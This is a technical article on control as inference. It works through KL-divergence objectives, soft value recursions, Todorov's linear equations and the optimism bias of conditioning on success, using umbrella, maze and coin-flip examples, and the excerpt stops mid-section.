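# Preferences as probability distributions over trajectories: control as inference and what it can express

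## Preferences written as probabilities over whole courses of events

Economists and engineers usually write an agent's preferences as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent then acts to maximize the average of that number. Another notation, developed mainly in control theory and computational neuroscience, writes preferences as a probability distribution over complete courses of events, with more probability on the courses the agent prefers. The agent then acts to bring the distribution of what actually happens close to the preferred one.

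Three research traditions represent preferences this way. Control as inference treats choosing actions as a statistical problem. Information-theoretic bounded rationality penalizes deliberation. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between a model and the world. The three use quite different terms but share a few definitions and one short piece of algebra.

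### Trajectories and how likely they are

A *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is a whole course of events from start to end: the states an agent passes through and the actions it takes on the way, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T, s_{T+1})$. Where the agent cannot see the state of the world, observations take the place of states. The agent controls its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$, a rule giving the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The environment supplies the *dynamics* $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probabilities with which it moves to the next state given the present state and the action. To find how likely a trajectory is, one multiplies the probabilities of its steps, as Levine (2018) does in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*:

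$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This is the *realised distribution*. Take a commuter who picks up an umbrella on four mornings in five, in a town where it rains on three days in ten whatever she does. The course "umbrella, then rain" has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and "no umbrella, then rain" has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. She can change the 0.8 but not the 0.3, and several of the formulation's awkward features result from that limit.

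A *utility* $U(\tau)$ assigns a number to a whole trajectory. Engineers usually define it as the sum of the rewards at each step, but the algebra below doesn't depend on that.

The last ingredient is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the expected log ratio of two distributions, taken under the first of them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\, \log \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

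The divergence from $p$ to $q$ is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the distributions, so with natural logarithms, the divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads nine times in ten is 0.51, but in the opposite direction it is 0.37. The divergence is infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to anything that has probability zero under $q$.

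### From a utility to a target

The *target distribution* $p^*$ expresses the agent's preferences. Given a utility, one builds it like this:

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_0(\tau)\, e^{\beta U(\tau)}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau p_0(\tau)\, e^{\beta U(\tau)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the *reference distribution*, which gives the probabilities of trajectories before accounting for preferences. Many authors call it the prior. The exponential makes trajectories with higher utility more probable relative to those with lower utility. The *inverse temperature* $\beta$, a positive number, sets how strongly differences in utility change the probabilities. $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

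Suppose a man can walk home along the river, through the park or beside the ring road, and that these three trajectories have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The reference distribution assigns each a probability of one third. With $\beta = 1$, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the target distribution. With $\beta = 3$, the target is much more concentrated on the river route.

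| Route | Utility | Reference | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.950 |
| Park | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| Ring road | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.002 |

Each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and 20.1 when $\beta = 3$. Ortega and Braun (2011) note in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, where they write $\alpha$ for $1/\beta$, that the target distribution approaches the reference as $\beta$ shrinks to zero and concentrates on the best option as $\beta$ grows. They interpret $\beta$ as a limit on deliberation, though the formula does not require that interpretation.

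*A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) argues for an exponential, rather than some other increasing function, from three requirements. The desirability of an event should be a real number. It should add up, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant equals the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given that one has had the coffee. And one event should be more desirable than another exactly when it is more probable. Probabilities of joint events multiply while rewards add, and the logarithm is the function that turns products into sums, so the reward $r$ of an event with probability $p$ has to be $k \log p$ for some positive constant $k$. Solving for $p$ gives the exponential $p = e^{r/k}$.

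The proof depends on the third requirement, which already assumes that more desirable outcomes are more probable. The resulting scale also differs from ordinary utility. A set of outcomes always scores at least as high as its best member, because the set's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. "Park or ring road" therefore scores higher than "park", whereas an expected-utility maximiser would rank a gamble between the two below the better option and above the worse one.

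Scores over a finite set of trajectories can always be converted into a distribution. Ortega and Braun also claim to prove this for any scores with an upper limit over a countable set of outcomes, but the conversion fails when infinitely many outcomes have the same score, because the sum in $Z$ is then infinite.

### The identity behind the formulation

The agent's aim is now to make $\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p^*)$ small, which one can call the *divergence objective*. A few lines of algebra connect it to utility. Take the logarithm of the target:

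$$\log p^*(\tau) = \log p_0(\tau) + \beta U(\tau) - \log Z$$

Put this into the definition of the divergence between the realised distribution and the target:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,\big[\log p_\pi(\tau) - \log p_0(\tau) - \beta U(\tau) + \log Z\big]$$

The first two logarithms, averaged under $p_\pi$, make up another KL divergence. The average of $U$ is the expected utility. $\log Z$ is a constant, and averaging leaves it alone. So

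$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p^*) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_0) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[U] + \log Z$$

The divergence from the reference is a cost: it grows as the agent's behaviour pulls the course of events away from what the reference would have produced. Expected utility enters with a minus sign, so more of it brings the agent closer to its target. $\log Z$ does not depend on the policy and plays no part in the choice. Dividing by $\beta$ and changing signs, one sees that an agent minimising the divergence is maximising

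$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_0)$$

This is a *free energy*, with the sign chosen so that larger values are better (much of the literature uses the opposite sign). Since a KL divergence is never negative, $F$ is at most $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$, and it equals that bound only if the agent's distribution over trajectories matches the target distribution exactly.

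The walk home shows the effect of the penalty for departing from the reference. With $\beta = 1$, $\log Z$ is 1.309. A man who always takes the river path has a divergence from the reference of $\log 3$, or 1.099, and an expected utility of 2, so his distance from the target is 1.099 − 2 + 1.309 = 0.408. A man who picks his route at random has zero divergence from the reference and an expected utility of 1, so his distance is 0 − 1 + 1.309 = 0.309. The random walker does better on the divergence objective, although his expected utility is half the other's. With $\beta = 3$, the distances are 0.051 for the man who always takes the river path and 1.952 for the random walker, so the ranking matches the one by expected utility. For both values of $\beta$, the ideal is to take the three routes with exactly the target's frequencies, not to take the river path every time.

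The order of the two distributions in the divergence also affects which policy fits best. Levine imagines a single action on a line, with high reward at −1 and +1 and low reward at 0, and a policy that can have only one peak. If the target distribution comes first, the best fit is centred on 0, the worst of the three actions. With the realised distribution first, as in the identity, the policy concentrates near −1 or +1.

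#### What goes into the reference

A good deal depends on whether $p_0$ already contains the true dynamics. If it does, together with some default policy $\pi_0$, then the environment's probabilities appear in both $p_\pi$ and $p_0$ and cancel in the ratio. The cost shrinks to a charge on actions alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

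Levine's target has this form, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform default policy, so the penalty for departing from the default amounts to a bonus for randomness in the agent's own actions. The resulting method is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) points out a drawback of this target, which is that the agent's preferences over its future inputs depend on the dynamics as well as on the reward. If the dynamics are removed from the target, the agent aims to meet each possible input with a frequency proportional to its exponentiated reward, and the objective also favours variety in those inputs.

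The target may be unattainable even when the reference includes the true dynamics. Suppose the commuter has a utility of 1 for a dry day and 0 for a wet one, with $\beta = 1$ and the town's real weather in $p_0$. The exponential reweights chance events as well as her choices, so her target has rain on about 14 per cent of days. It will still rain on 30 per cent of days whatever she does with her umbrella, so her divergence from the target cannot fall below about 0.09. Whether an agent plans with the reweighted weather or the real weather determines how it treats gambles.

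### Reading a utility back from a target

The definition also runs in reverse. Given a target, a reference and a value of $\beta$,

$$U(\tau) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)} + \text{constant}$$

For the walk home with $\beta = 1$, the log ratios are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, and adding 1.31 to each recovers the utilities 2, 1 and 0. The missing constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every utility changes no choice. A trajectory with positive probability under the reference and zero probability under the target has a utility of minus infinity, so it is absolutely prohibited.

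The target $p^*$ alone does not determine $p_0$, $\beta$ and $U$. The target (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) came from a uniform reference, $\beta = 1$ and utilities 2, 1, 0, but a uniform reference with $\beta = 2$ and utilities 1, ½, 0 gives the same result. So does a reference that runs the other way, with 0.090 on the river and 0.665 on the ring road, combined with utilities 4, 2, 0. A man with no preferences would also have this target if his reference were (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Economists would call this a problem of identification, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes as the question of whether data can tell the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives.

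The technical papers mostly treat the division of a target distribution into an initial distribution, a reward and a temperature as a convenience. Levine assumes a uniform distribution over actions before preferences, and remarks that he loses no generality because any other choice can be moved into the reward. The temperature can likewise be multiplied into the reward. Ortega and Braun's 2011 paper goes further by giving the initial distribution its own utility. A new task adds a second utility, and the final behaviour reflects the sum. On that view, every starting point already contains earlier preferences. The division doesn't matter for designing a controller, because the designer picks all three quantities. It matters a great deal for working out what a person or an animal values, because the same target could come from strong desires overcoming a contrary habit or from habit alone.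 Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the target, such as a record of how the agent behaves when nothing is at stake.

### Preference is not prediction

A probability of 0.665 on the river path expresses how strongly the man prefers that path, not how likely he is to take it. Three distributions over the same trajectories are easy to confuse. The target expresses what the agent prefers. The realised distribution is what its policy and the real dynamics produce. The agent's *prediction* is what it expects to happen, based on running a policy through its own model of the dynamics. When planning, the agent has no access to the realised distribution, so in practice it brings its prediction close to its target and relies on its model being right.

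A prediction that doesn't match events should be revised, whereas an unmet target is a reason to act. If the commuter expects rain on 14 days in a hundred and it rains on 30, she should change her expectation. If 14 is only the number she would prefer, the extra rain is no reason to change her preference, but it is a reason to carry an umbrella or move house. Using the target as a forecast would be wishful thinking and would leave her unprepared for the rain.

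The literature does not always keep the two apart, partly because work on active inference calls the target "prior preferences" and describes it in terms of belief. Ortega and Braun merge them most fully in their 2009 paper, where the agent has a single distribution over its exchanges with the environment. One part of the distribution generates the agent's actions, another part predicts its observations, and the logarithm of the whole is its reward. The agent's expected reward is then lower than that of the agent and environment together by exactly the KL divergence between the observations the environment produces and the observations the agent predicted. In their example, a learner faces a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and the shortfall goes to zero as its estimate of the coin improves. This works as a description of learning but is odd as a description of wanting, since such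 an agent can raise its reward just by coming to expect whatever happens anyway.

Hafner and colleagues also use one distribution as both model and preference, but they state when each role applies. If the agent cannot influence its inputs, it can reduce the divergence only by adjusting its beliefs, which is ordinary statistical inference. If it can influence them, it can also act. In that case, they warn against assuming that future inputs already follow the target, "because there would be no need to intervene".

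### Where the idea came from

Levine traces the link between choosing and inferring to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1960 described how an algorithm for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements could also solve a class of control problems. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) starts with Cooper and Shachter, who replaced reward with an auxiliary random variable, so that maximising reward became maximising the likelihood of a desired observation. Toussaint and Storkey later extended this to problems with no fixed end.

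Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) introduced the KL divergence as a cost of control. Its agents directly rescale the probabilities with which a system moves from state to state, and the cost is proportional to the divergence between the controlled and the uncontrolled probabilities. Todorov (2009) writes the cost of a step as $q(x) + \mathrm{KL}(u(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x))$, where $q$ measures how undesirable the state $x$ is, $u$ stands for the controlled dynamics and $p$ for the passive ones. These are the two policy-dependent terms of the identity, written for a single step. Todorov chose this cost for computational reasons, since an exponential transformation then makes the equation for the best policy linear and so much easier to solve. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* states as a theorem that the optimum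 is the same whether the divergence is penalised at each step or once over the whole trajectory. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, restated Todorov's problems as the minimisation of a KL divergence, which let them apply approximate inference to a block-stacking task and a cooperative game too complex for exact calculation. Toussaint reached much the same framework through graphical models. Ziebart worked in the other direction, from observed behaviour back to the reward that would explain it.

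Ortega and Braun derived the same formula from axioms and thermodynamics. They start with a gas particle in a box. Narrowing down the particle's location means compressing the box, which takes work proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which the volume shrinks. If every change in a decision-maker's probabilities requires physical work in this way, a KL term belongs in the objective. Friston's active inference began from a theory of the brain and uses a quantity called expected free energy for planning, which is similar but not identical to the divergence objective.

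Hafner and colleagues, a group that included both Ortega and Friston, proposed a common frame for all of this. They divide everything random about an agent and its world into sensory inputs $x$ and the remaining variables $z$, which may be actions, longer-lasting skills, beliefs about hidden states or the parameters of a model. The agent minimises the divergence between the actual joint distribution of $x$ and $z$ and a target for both, and this splits into two parts:

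$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,z) \,\|\, p^*(x,z)\big) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid z) \,\|\, p^*(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p^*(z \mid x) - \log p(z)\big]$$

The first part measures how far the inputs differ from the preferred ones. The expectation after the minus sign is a lower bound on how much the inputs reveal about $z$, so minimizing the divergence favors informative inputs. The method that results depends on what $z$ contains and whether the target links it to $x$. If $z$ contains actions and the target does not link them to $x$, the result is maximum entropy reinforcement learning. If the target does link them, the agent seeks influence over what it will sense, which the literature calls empowerment. If $z$ contains model parameters, the agent seeks experiences that teach it how its world works.

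The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. It argues that a distribution is a more general object to aim at than a utility, since every system has a distribution but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. It also concedes that one can trivially describe any settled system as minimising a divergence by taking its actual distribution as its target. Claiming that an agent minimises a divergence is therefore informative only if one specifies which targets are allowed independently of the agent's behaviour. Using the KL divergence is a further assumption, and another measure could lead to different behaviour when the target is out of reach, as it is for the commuter.

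## A route through a maze: computing choices by probabilistic inference

In a small maze where each action has only one possible result, a walker at the entrance can turn left, into a corridor with one way out, or right, into a room with four doors. The left-hand route has a utility of 2, and each of the four right-hand routes has a utility of 1. A walker who maximises utility always turns left, but one who follows the target distribution turns left only some of the time, with a probability that depends on $\beta$ and the reference distribution. We can compute that probability with the same calculation statisticians use to infer hidden causes from evidence.

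### Conditioning on success

Levine turns the choice into an inference by attaching an artificial yes-or-no variable $O_t$, the *optimality variable*, to each time step. The probability of a yes is the exponential of the reward:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}$$

(This assumes $\beta = 1$; otherwise the exponent is $\beta r$.) We then assume that every answer was yes and infer which actions the walker probably took. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the rewards cannot be positive, so Levine suggests subtracting the largest reward from all of them, which does not affect the choices. In the maze, where the only reward comes at the last step, the left-hand route then has a reward of 0 and each right-hand route has a reward of −1.

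If a thousand walkers each pick one of the five routes at random, about 200 take the left-hand route, and all of them succeed because $e^0 = 1$. The other 800 go right and succeed with probability $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, so about 294 of them succeed. That makes 494 successful walkers, and an agent that copies them goes right about 60 per cent of the time. This is *conditioning on success*. It reproduces the target distribution because the target is, by definition, the reference multiplied by the exponentiated utility and rescaled.

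The name "optimality variable" is a little misleading, because a right-hand route gets a yes 37 per cent of the time although it is never the best route, and because nothing in the maze corresponds to the variable. Levine points out that multiplying in the exponentiated rewards directly, as Ziebart did, gives the same results without the variables.

The exponential is also a choice. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) describes a planning method in which a trajectory succeeds only if its reward passes a threshold. The maze agent would always go left if the threshold were 1.5, but at 0.5 every route would succeed, so the agent would follow the reference distribution.

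### Backward messages and soft values

Simulating walkers and discarding the failures is practical for five routes but not for a large maze. Someone crossing ten blocks by ten of city streets without a detour has 184,756 possible routes but passes through a grid of only 121 corners. Levine's algorithm works through the states instead of the routes. It starts at the end and moves back one step at a time, computing the probability that all the remaining steps succeed. These probabilities are the *backward messages*, written $m$ here:

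$$m_t(s,a) = e^{r(s,a)}\, m_{t+1}(s'), \qquad m_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, m_t(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, $\pi_0$ is the default policy, and the message after the last step is 1. Bayes' rule then gives the agent's policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{m_t(s,a)}{m_t(s)}$$

To choose uniformly among the five routes, the default policy must turn left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8, then pick each door with probability 0.25. The message in the corridor is 1 and the message in the room is 0.368. The message at the entrance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.494, which is the share of the thousand walkers who succeeded. The probability of turning left is 0.2 / 0.494, or 0.405, as before.

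The logarithms of the messages have a familiar form. With $Q = \log m_t(s,a)$ and $V = \log m_t(s)$, the recursion becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Ordinary planning uses nearly the same recursion, the Bellman equation, but takes the value of a state to be the highest $Q$ among its actions. Here the value is the logarithm of the average of the exponentials of $Q$. If two actions are equally likely by default and have $Q$ values of 2 and 1, the result is 1.62, between their average and their maximum. If the values are 20 and 10, it is 19.3, which is proportionally much closer to the maximum. For this reason Levine calls $V$ and $Q$ *soft value functions*.

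Under certain dynamics, the resulting policy matches the target exactly. To see why, multiply the policy's probabilities along one route. Each step contributes $\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)\, e^{r(s_t,a_t)}\, m_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) / m_t(s_t)$, and the message on top at one step cancels the message underneath at the next. What remains is

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\, e^{U(\tau)}}{m_1(s_1)}$$

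The message at the entrance is the sum $Z$, so the right-hand side is the target distribution and the KL divergence is zero. This works because the actions in such a maze determine the whole trajectory. When chance also affects the trajectory, it can be impossible to match the target distribution, as it was for the commuter.

### Counting routes or counting turns

Suppose the thousand walkers now choose left or right by tossing a coin, and those who go right pick a door at random. All of the roughly 500 who go left succeed, as do 184 of the roughly 500 who go right. Of the 684 successful walkers, 500 went left, or 73 per cent, although the maze, the utilities and $\beta$ are the same as before.

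The difference comes entirely from the reference distribution. When it is uniform over routes, each right-hand route starts out as likely as the left-hand one, whereas the four right-hand routes have a combined probability of one half when it is uniform over the actions at each junction. The odds of going right are therefore four times higher with the reference that is uniform over routes. With $\beta = 1$, this is equivalent to adding $\log 4$, or 1.39, to the utility of every right-hand route, which is more than the left-hand route's advantage of 1.

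It is easy to make this choice without noticing. Levine takes the default policy to be uniform over a fixed set of actions. Its probabilities are then constant, so he can drop them and write the soft value as the logarithm of an unweighted sum of exponentials. In a maze where some places have more exits than others, dropping the probabilities makes the reference uniform over routes. With the original utilities, the room then has a soft value of $1 + \log 4 = 2.39$, higher than the utility of any route through it. If the map showed one of the four doors as two, the agent would go right 65 per cent of the time instead of 60.

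Whether the number of routes should affect the agent's choice depends on what the reference distribution represents. If it describes a habit, or what would happen without any effort, we can answer the question by observation. If it is only meant to express having no preference, a uniform distribution over routes is as justified as a uniform distribution over turns, but the two lead the agent in opposite directions.

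Taking the most probable option instead of sampling does not remove the difficulty. With $\beta = 1$ and the route reference, the left-hand route is the most probable single route, at 0.405 against 0.149 for each of the others, but the most probable first turn is right. An agent that picks the most probable route gets a utility of 2, whereas one that picks the most probable action at each junction gets 1. Kappen and colleagues used the step-by-step rule successfully in their block-stacking task. On a ring of four positions, it spread a tower of four blocks into single blocks and then rebuilt the tower at the opposite position.

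### Reward plus entropy

With the route reference, the divergence objective is that of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, expected utility plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[U] + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\big[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big]$$

The *entropy* $H$ of a distribution is the average of minus the logarithm of its probabilities. It is zero when one action is certain and $\log 4$ when four are equally likely.

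In the maze with $\beta = 1$, always going left scores 2, with no entropy. Always going right and choosing a door at random scores 2.386, from a utility of 1 and an entropy of 1.386. The target distribution has an expected utility of 1.405 and an entropy of 1.500, for the highest possible total of 2.905. So going right is consistent with maximizing this total. With the coin-toss reference, a penalty for departing from the default policy replaces the entropy bonus, and choosing among the four doors at random adds nothing to the score.

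Engineers have practical reasons for wanting the randomness. Levine shows that a learning algorithm can include it by subtracting the logarithm of each action's probability from its reward, which favours actions the agent rarely takes. Millidge and colleagues credit the entropy term with making algorithms more stable and robust, and report that methods built this way often outperform their non-random counterparts. One such method is the widely used soft actor-critic, which learns a policy and soft values together. These advantages mostly apply to an agent that is still learning. The maze agent already knows every route, and its randomness loses it about 0.6 of the 2 units of utility it could have had.

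The cost falls as $\beta$ grows, because the entropy bonus is divided by $\beta$. The table gives the probability of going left.

| Reference distribution | β near 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over routes | 20% | 40% | 83% | 97% |
| Uniform over actions at each junction | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

In the limit of very large $\beta$, both agents always go left, just as they would under ordinary reward maximisation. But when routes tie for best, the reference still determines how often an agent takes each one. If the left-hand route also had a utility of 1, the agent with the route reference would go right 80 per cent of the time at every value of $\beta$.

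### Todorov's linear equation

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, derives the same recursion from the cost of control. His agents, described earlier, change the passive dynamics $p(x' \mid x)$, which in a maze would be aimless wandering, into controlled dynamics $u(x' \mid x)$. The cost of each step is $q(x)$ plus the KL divergence between the two. The agents cannot make moves that have zero probability under the passive dynamics, so they cannot walk through walls. Todorov's 2006 paper interprets the divergence as an expected payment. Before each move, the agent sets a price, which may be negative, for every possible next state, and then pays the price of the state that occurs.

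Let $v(x)$ be the lowest expected cost of getting from $x$ to the goal. The Bellman equation for it is

$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u \sum_{x'} u(x' \mid x) \left[ \log \frac{u(x' \mid x)}{p(x' \mid x)} + v(x') \right]$$

The minimum makes such equations hard, because in general one has to search for the best action at every state. Todorov removes it by defining the *desirability* of a state as $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$, which is high where the remaining cost is low. The bracket becomes $\log \frac{u}{pz}$. The products $p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')$ do not add up to one, so let $G(x)$ be their sum and divide by it. The expression to minimise is then

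$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left(u \,\Big\|\, \frac{pz}{G}\right) - \log G$$

The divergence is zero when $u = pz/G$, which is therefore the best control, and only $-\log G$ remains. Substituting this into the Bellman equation and taking exponentials gives

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')$$

Each state's desirability is now a weighted sum of its neighbours' desirabilities, so the problem is a set of linear equations. The desirabilities are the backward messages again, with costs as negative rewards and wandering as the default policy. In Todorov's simplest example, an agent can bias a fair coin, where heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The best bias gives heads 27 per cent of the time, the same split as at the maze's entrance under the coin-toss reference.

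Another advantage of linear equations is that their solutions can be added together. If an agent has the desirabilities for each exit of a maze separately, it can value a new mixture of exits by taking a weighted sum, without planning again. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* bases a model of planning in the brain on a similar property. In this model, an agent stores a matrix of how close each state is to every other under a default policy, and uses it to work out new values when the rewards at its goals change.

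Todorov notes that the cost of reaching a goal is lower when there are several ways to reach it, and regards this as a preference for error tolerance. With wandering as the reference, the effect depends on the share of exits that are good, so the four equally good doors in the maze have the same effect as one door would. If three of them were dead ends, the agent would go left 92 per cent of the time instead of 73. That shift makes sense if steering takes effort or the agent is likely to be knocked off course. It is harder to justify for the maze agent, whose actions never go wrong.

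In the same paper, Todorov tests the limit in which the method reduces to ordinary planning. He assigns a cost $\rho$ to each step spent away from the destination. The cost of steering is bounded, so as $\rho$ grows, $v/\rho$ approaches the length of the shortest path. On a 2003 map of 190,914 internet routers, with $\rho = 40$, rounding $v/\rho$ down gave every shortest path length exactly. The computation was about five times faster than the dynamic programming he compared it with, but he did not thoroughly compare it with specialised shortest-path algorithms. On a real computer, $\rho$ cannot grow without limit, because $e^{-\rho}$ eventually becomes too small to distinguish from zero.

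The method requires that the control cost be a KL divergence and that control produce only transitions that the system's own noise could also produce. Todorov considers the second condition more serious, since it excludes systems with disturbances that the controls cannot counter directly.

### Sums over paths

Kappen (2004), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, had already found a similar simplification for noisy movement through continuous space. He writes the remaining cost as $-\lambda \log \psi$, where $\lambda$ acts as a temperature, so $1/\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$. Here $\psi$, which physicists call a path integral, is an average of $e^{-\text{cost}/\lambda}$ over the paths the system might take without control. His equation is linear only if the cost function penalises control less in directions where the noise is stronger. Kappen and colleagues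 later showed that this method is a special case of minimising a KL divergence over trajectories. Braun, Ortega and colleagues, in *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, write its solution as a reference distribution over paths multiplied by exponentiated utility, which is the same form as the target distribution.

A controller can choose a direction by simulating many uncontrolled paths, weighting each by its success, and averaging their first movements. This works badly when success is rare. In Kappen's test, a particle had to pass through one of two slits in a barrier, and most of the simulated paths hit the barrier. Even with 100,000 paths, the estimated cost was off by as much as 6 at some starting points. When he concentrated the simulation around the best noise-free path through each slit, 100 paths per starting point reduced the largest error to about 0.1.

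## A gamble: how the formulation yields risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse choice

Every action in the maze had one possible result. Suppose instead that an agent must choose between a sure utility of 5 and a fair coin flip that yields 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Both options have an expected utility of 5, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent. An agent that works from a target distribution may prefer either option or be indifferent, depending on how it treats the coin. Unless stated otherwise, $\beta = 1$ and the default policy picks each option half of the time.

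### Optimism from conditioning on success

As in the maze, we can let a thousand agents choose at random and copy the successful ones. If we subtract the largest utility from each outcome's utility, the sure option succeeds with probability $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, while heads always succeeds and tails succeeds about once in 22,000 tries. About 500 agents take the sure 5, and three or four of them succeed. The other 500 flip the coin, and the 250 or so who get heads all succeed. Nearly 99 per cent of the successful agents flipped the coin, so an agent that copies them flips it nearly every time.

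The backward messages give the same result. The score of the flip is the logarithm of the average exponentiated utility:

$$\ln\left(0.5\, e^{0} + 0.5\, e^{10}\right) \approx 9.31$$

The sure option scores 5, so the agent prefers the gamble, and it would do so even at very poor odds. It would rank a sure 5 equal to a lottery that pays 10 with a probability of only 0.67 per cent and otherwise nothing, although the lottery's expected utility is 0.07. Losses hardly affect the score. If tails had a utility of −1,000, the flip would still score 9.31, although its expected utility would be −495.

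Levine traces the problem to the step that passes values backwards through a chance event. With uncertain dynamics, the recursion for $Q$ becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{V(s')}\right]$$

A single very good outcome dominates the average of exponentials, even when other outcomes are likely and extremely bad, because conditioning on success changes the probabilities of everything in the trajectory, including the coin flip. Given that an agent flipped and succeeded, the probability that the coin landed heads is 99.995 per cent, and the agent chooses as if the coin landed heads that often. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can control the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. For a coin that always lands heads, the penalty is its KL divergence from a fair coin, which is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while expected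 utility rises by 5, to 10. Subtracting 0.69 from 10 gives the score of 9.31.

The inference is valid. If success were a real event with these probabilities, flipping would be the right choice, because it succeeds half the time and the sure option succeeds less than once in a hundred. The problem is that the inference averages the exponentials of the utilities, whereas an expected-utility maximiser averages the utilities themselves.

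The optimistic recursion is wrong only for an agent that cannot influence the coin. Todorov's agents can change the dynamics by accepting a penalty, so it makes sense for them to count on favourable moves. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, classify his problems as the special case in which every random variable is one of the agent's own actions.

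### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair is to forbid any change to the coin. When statisticians cannot use a distribution directly, they often replace it with the closest member of a more manageable family, a technique called variational inference. Levine uses the family of distributions that contain the true dynamics and leave only the policy free:

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

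Since the target's reference contains the same dynamics, they cancel in the divergence, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} - r(s_t, a_t)\right] + \log Z$$

To minimise this, we work backwards from the last step. Let $V(s')$ be the best score the agent can achieve from state $s'$ onwards. At state $s$ it has to maximise

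$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

With the soft value $V(s)$ defined as in the maze, this expression equals $V(s)$ minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0\, e^{Q - V}$, so the best policy is $\pi = \pi_0\, e^{Q-V}$.

This recursion differs from the optimistic one only in $Q$, which now uses the ordinary expected value of $V$ instead of the logarithm of an average of exponentials. For the coin, $Q$ is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as for the sure option, so the agent now picks each option half the time. If tails had a utility of −1,000, $Q$ would be −495 and the agent would almost never flip.

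The repaired agent cannot match its target, which puts almost all its probability on trajectories with heads. For this gamble, $\log Z$ is 8.63 and the best score any policy can reach is 5, so the divergence is at least 3.63. Levine shows that the score is also a lower bound on the log probability of success, and at the best score the gap between the two is 3.63.

The divergence objective already contains this repair, since the realised distribution always includes the real dynamics. An agent becomes optimistic when it takes its policy directly from the target instead of looking for the policy whose realised distribution is closest to the target. But the target doesn't specify that the coin is outside the agent's control, so whoever sets up the problem has to add that information.

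### The certainty equivalent

The optimistic score and the repaired one are two values of a single formula. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure utility that an agent ranks equal to it. Here it takes the form

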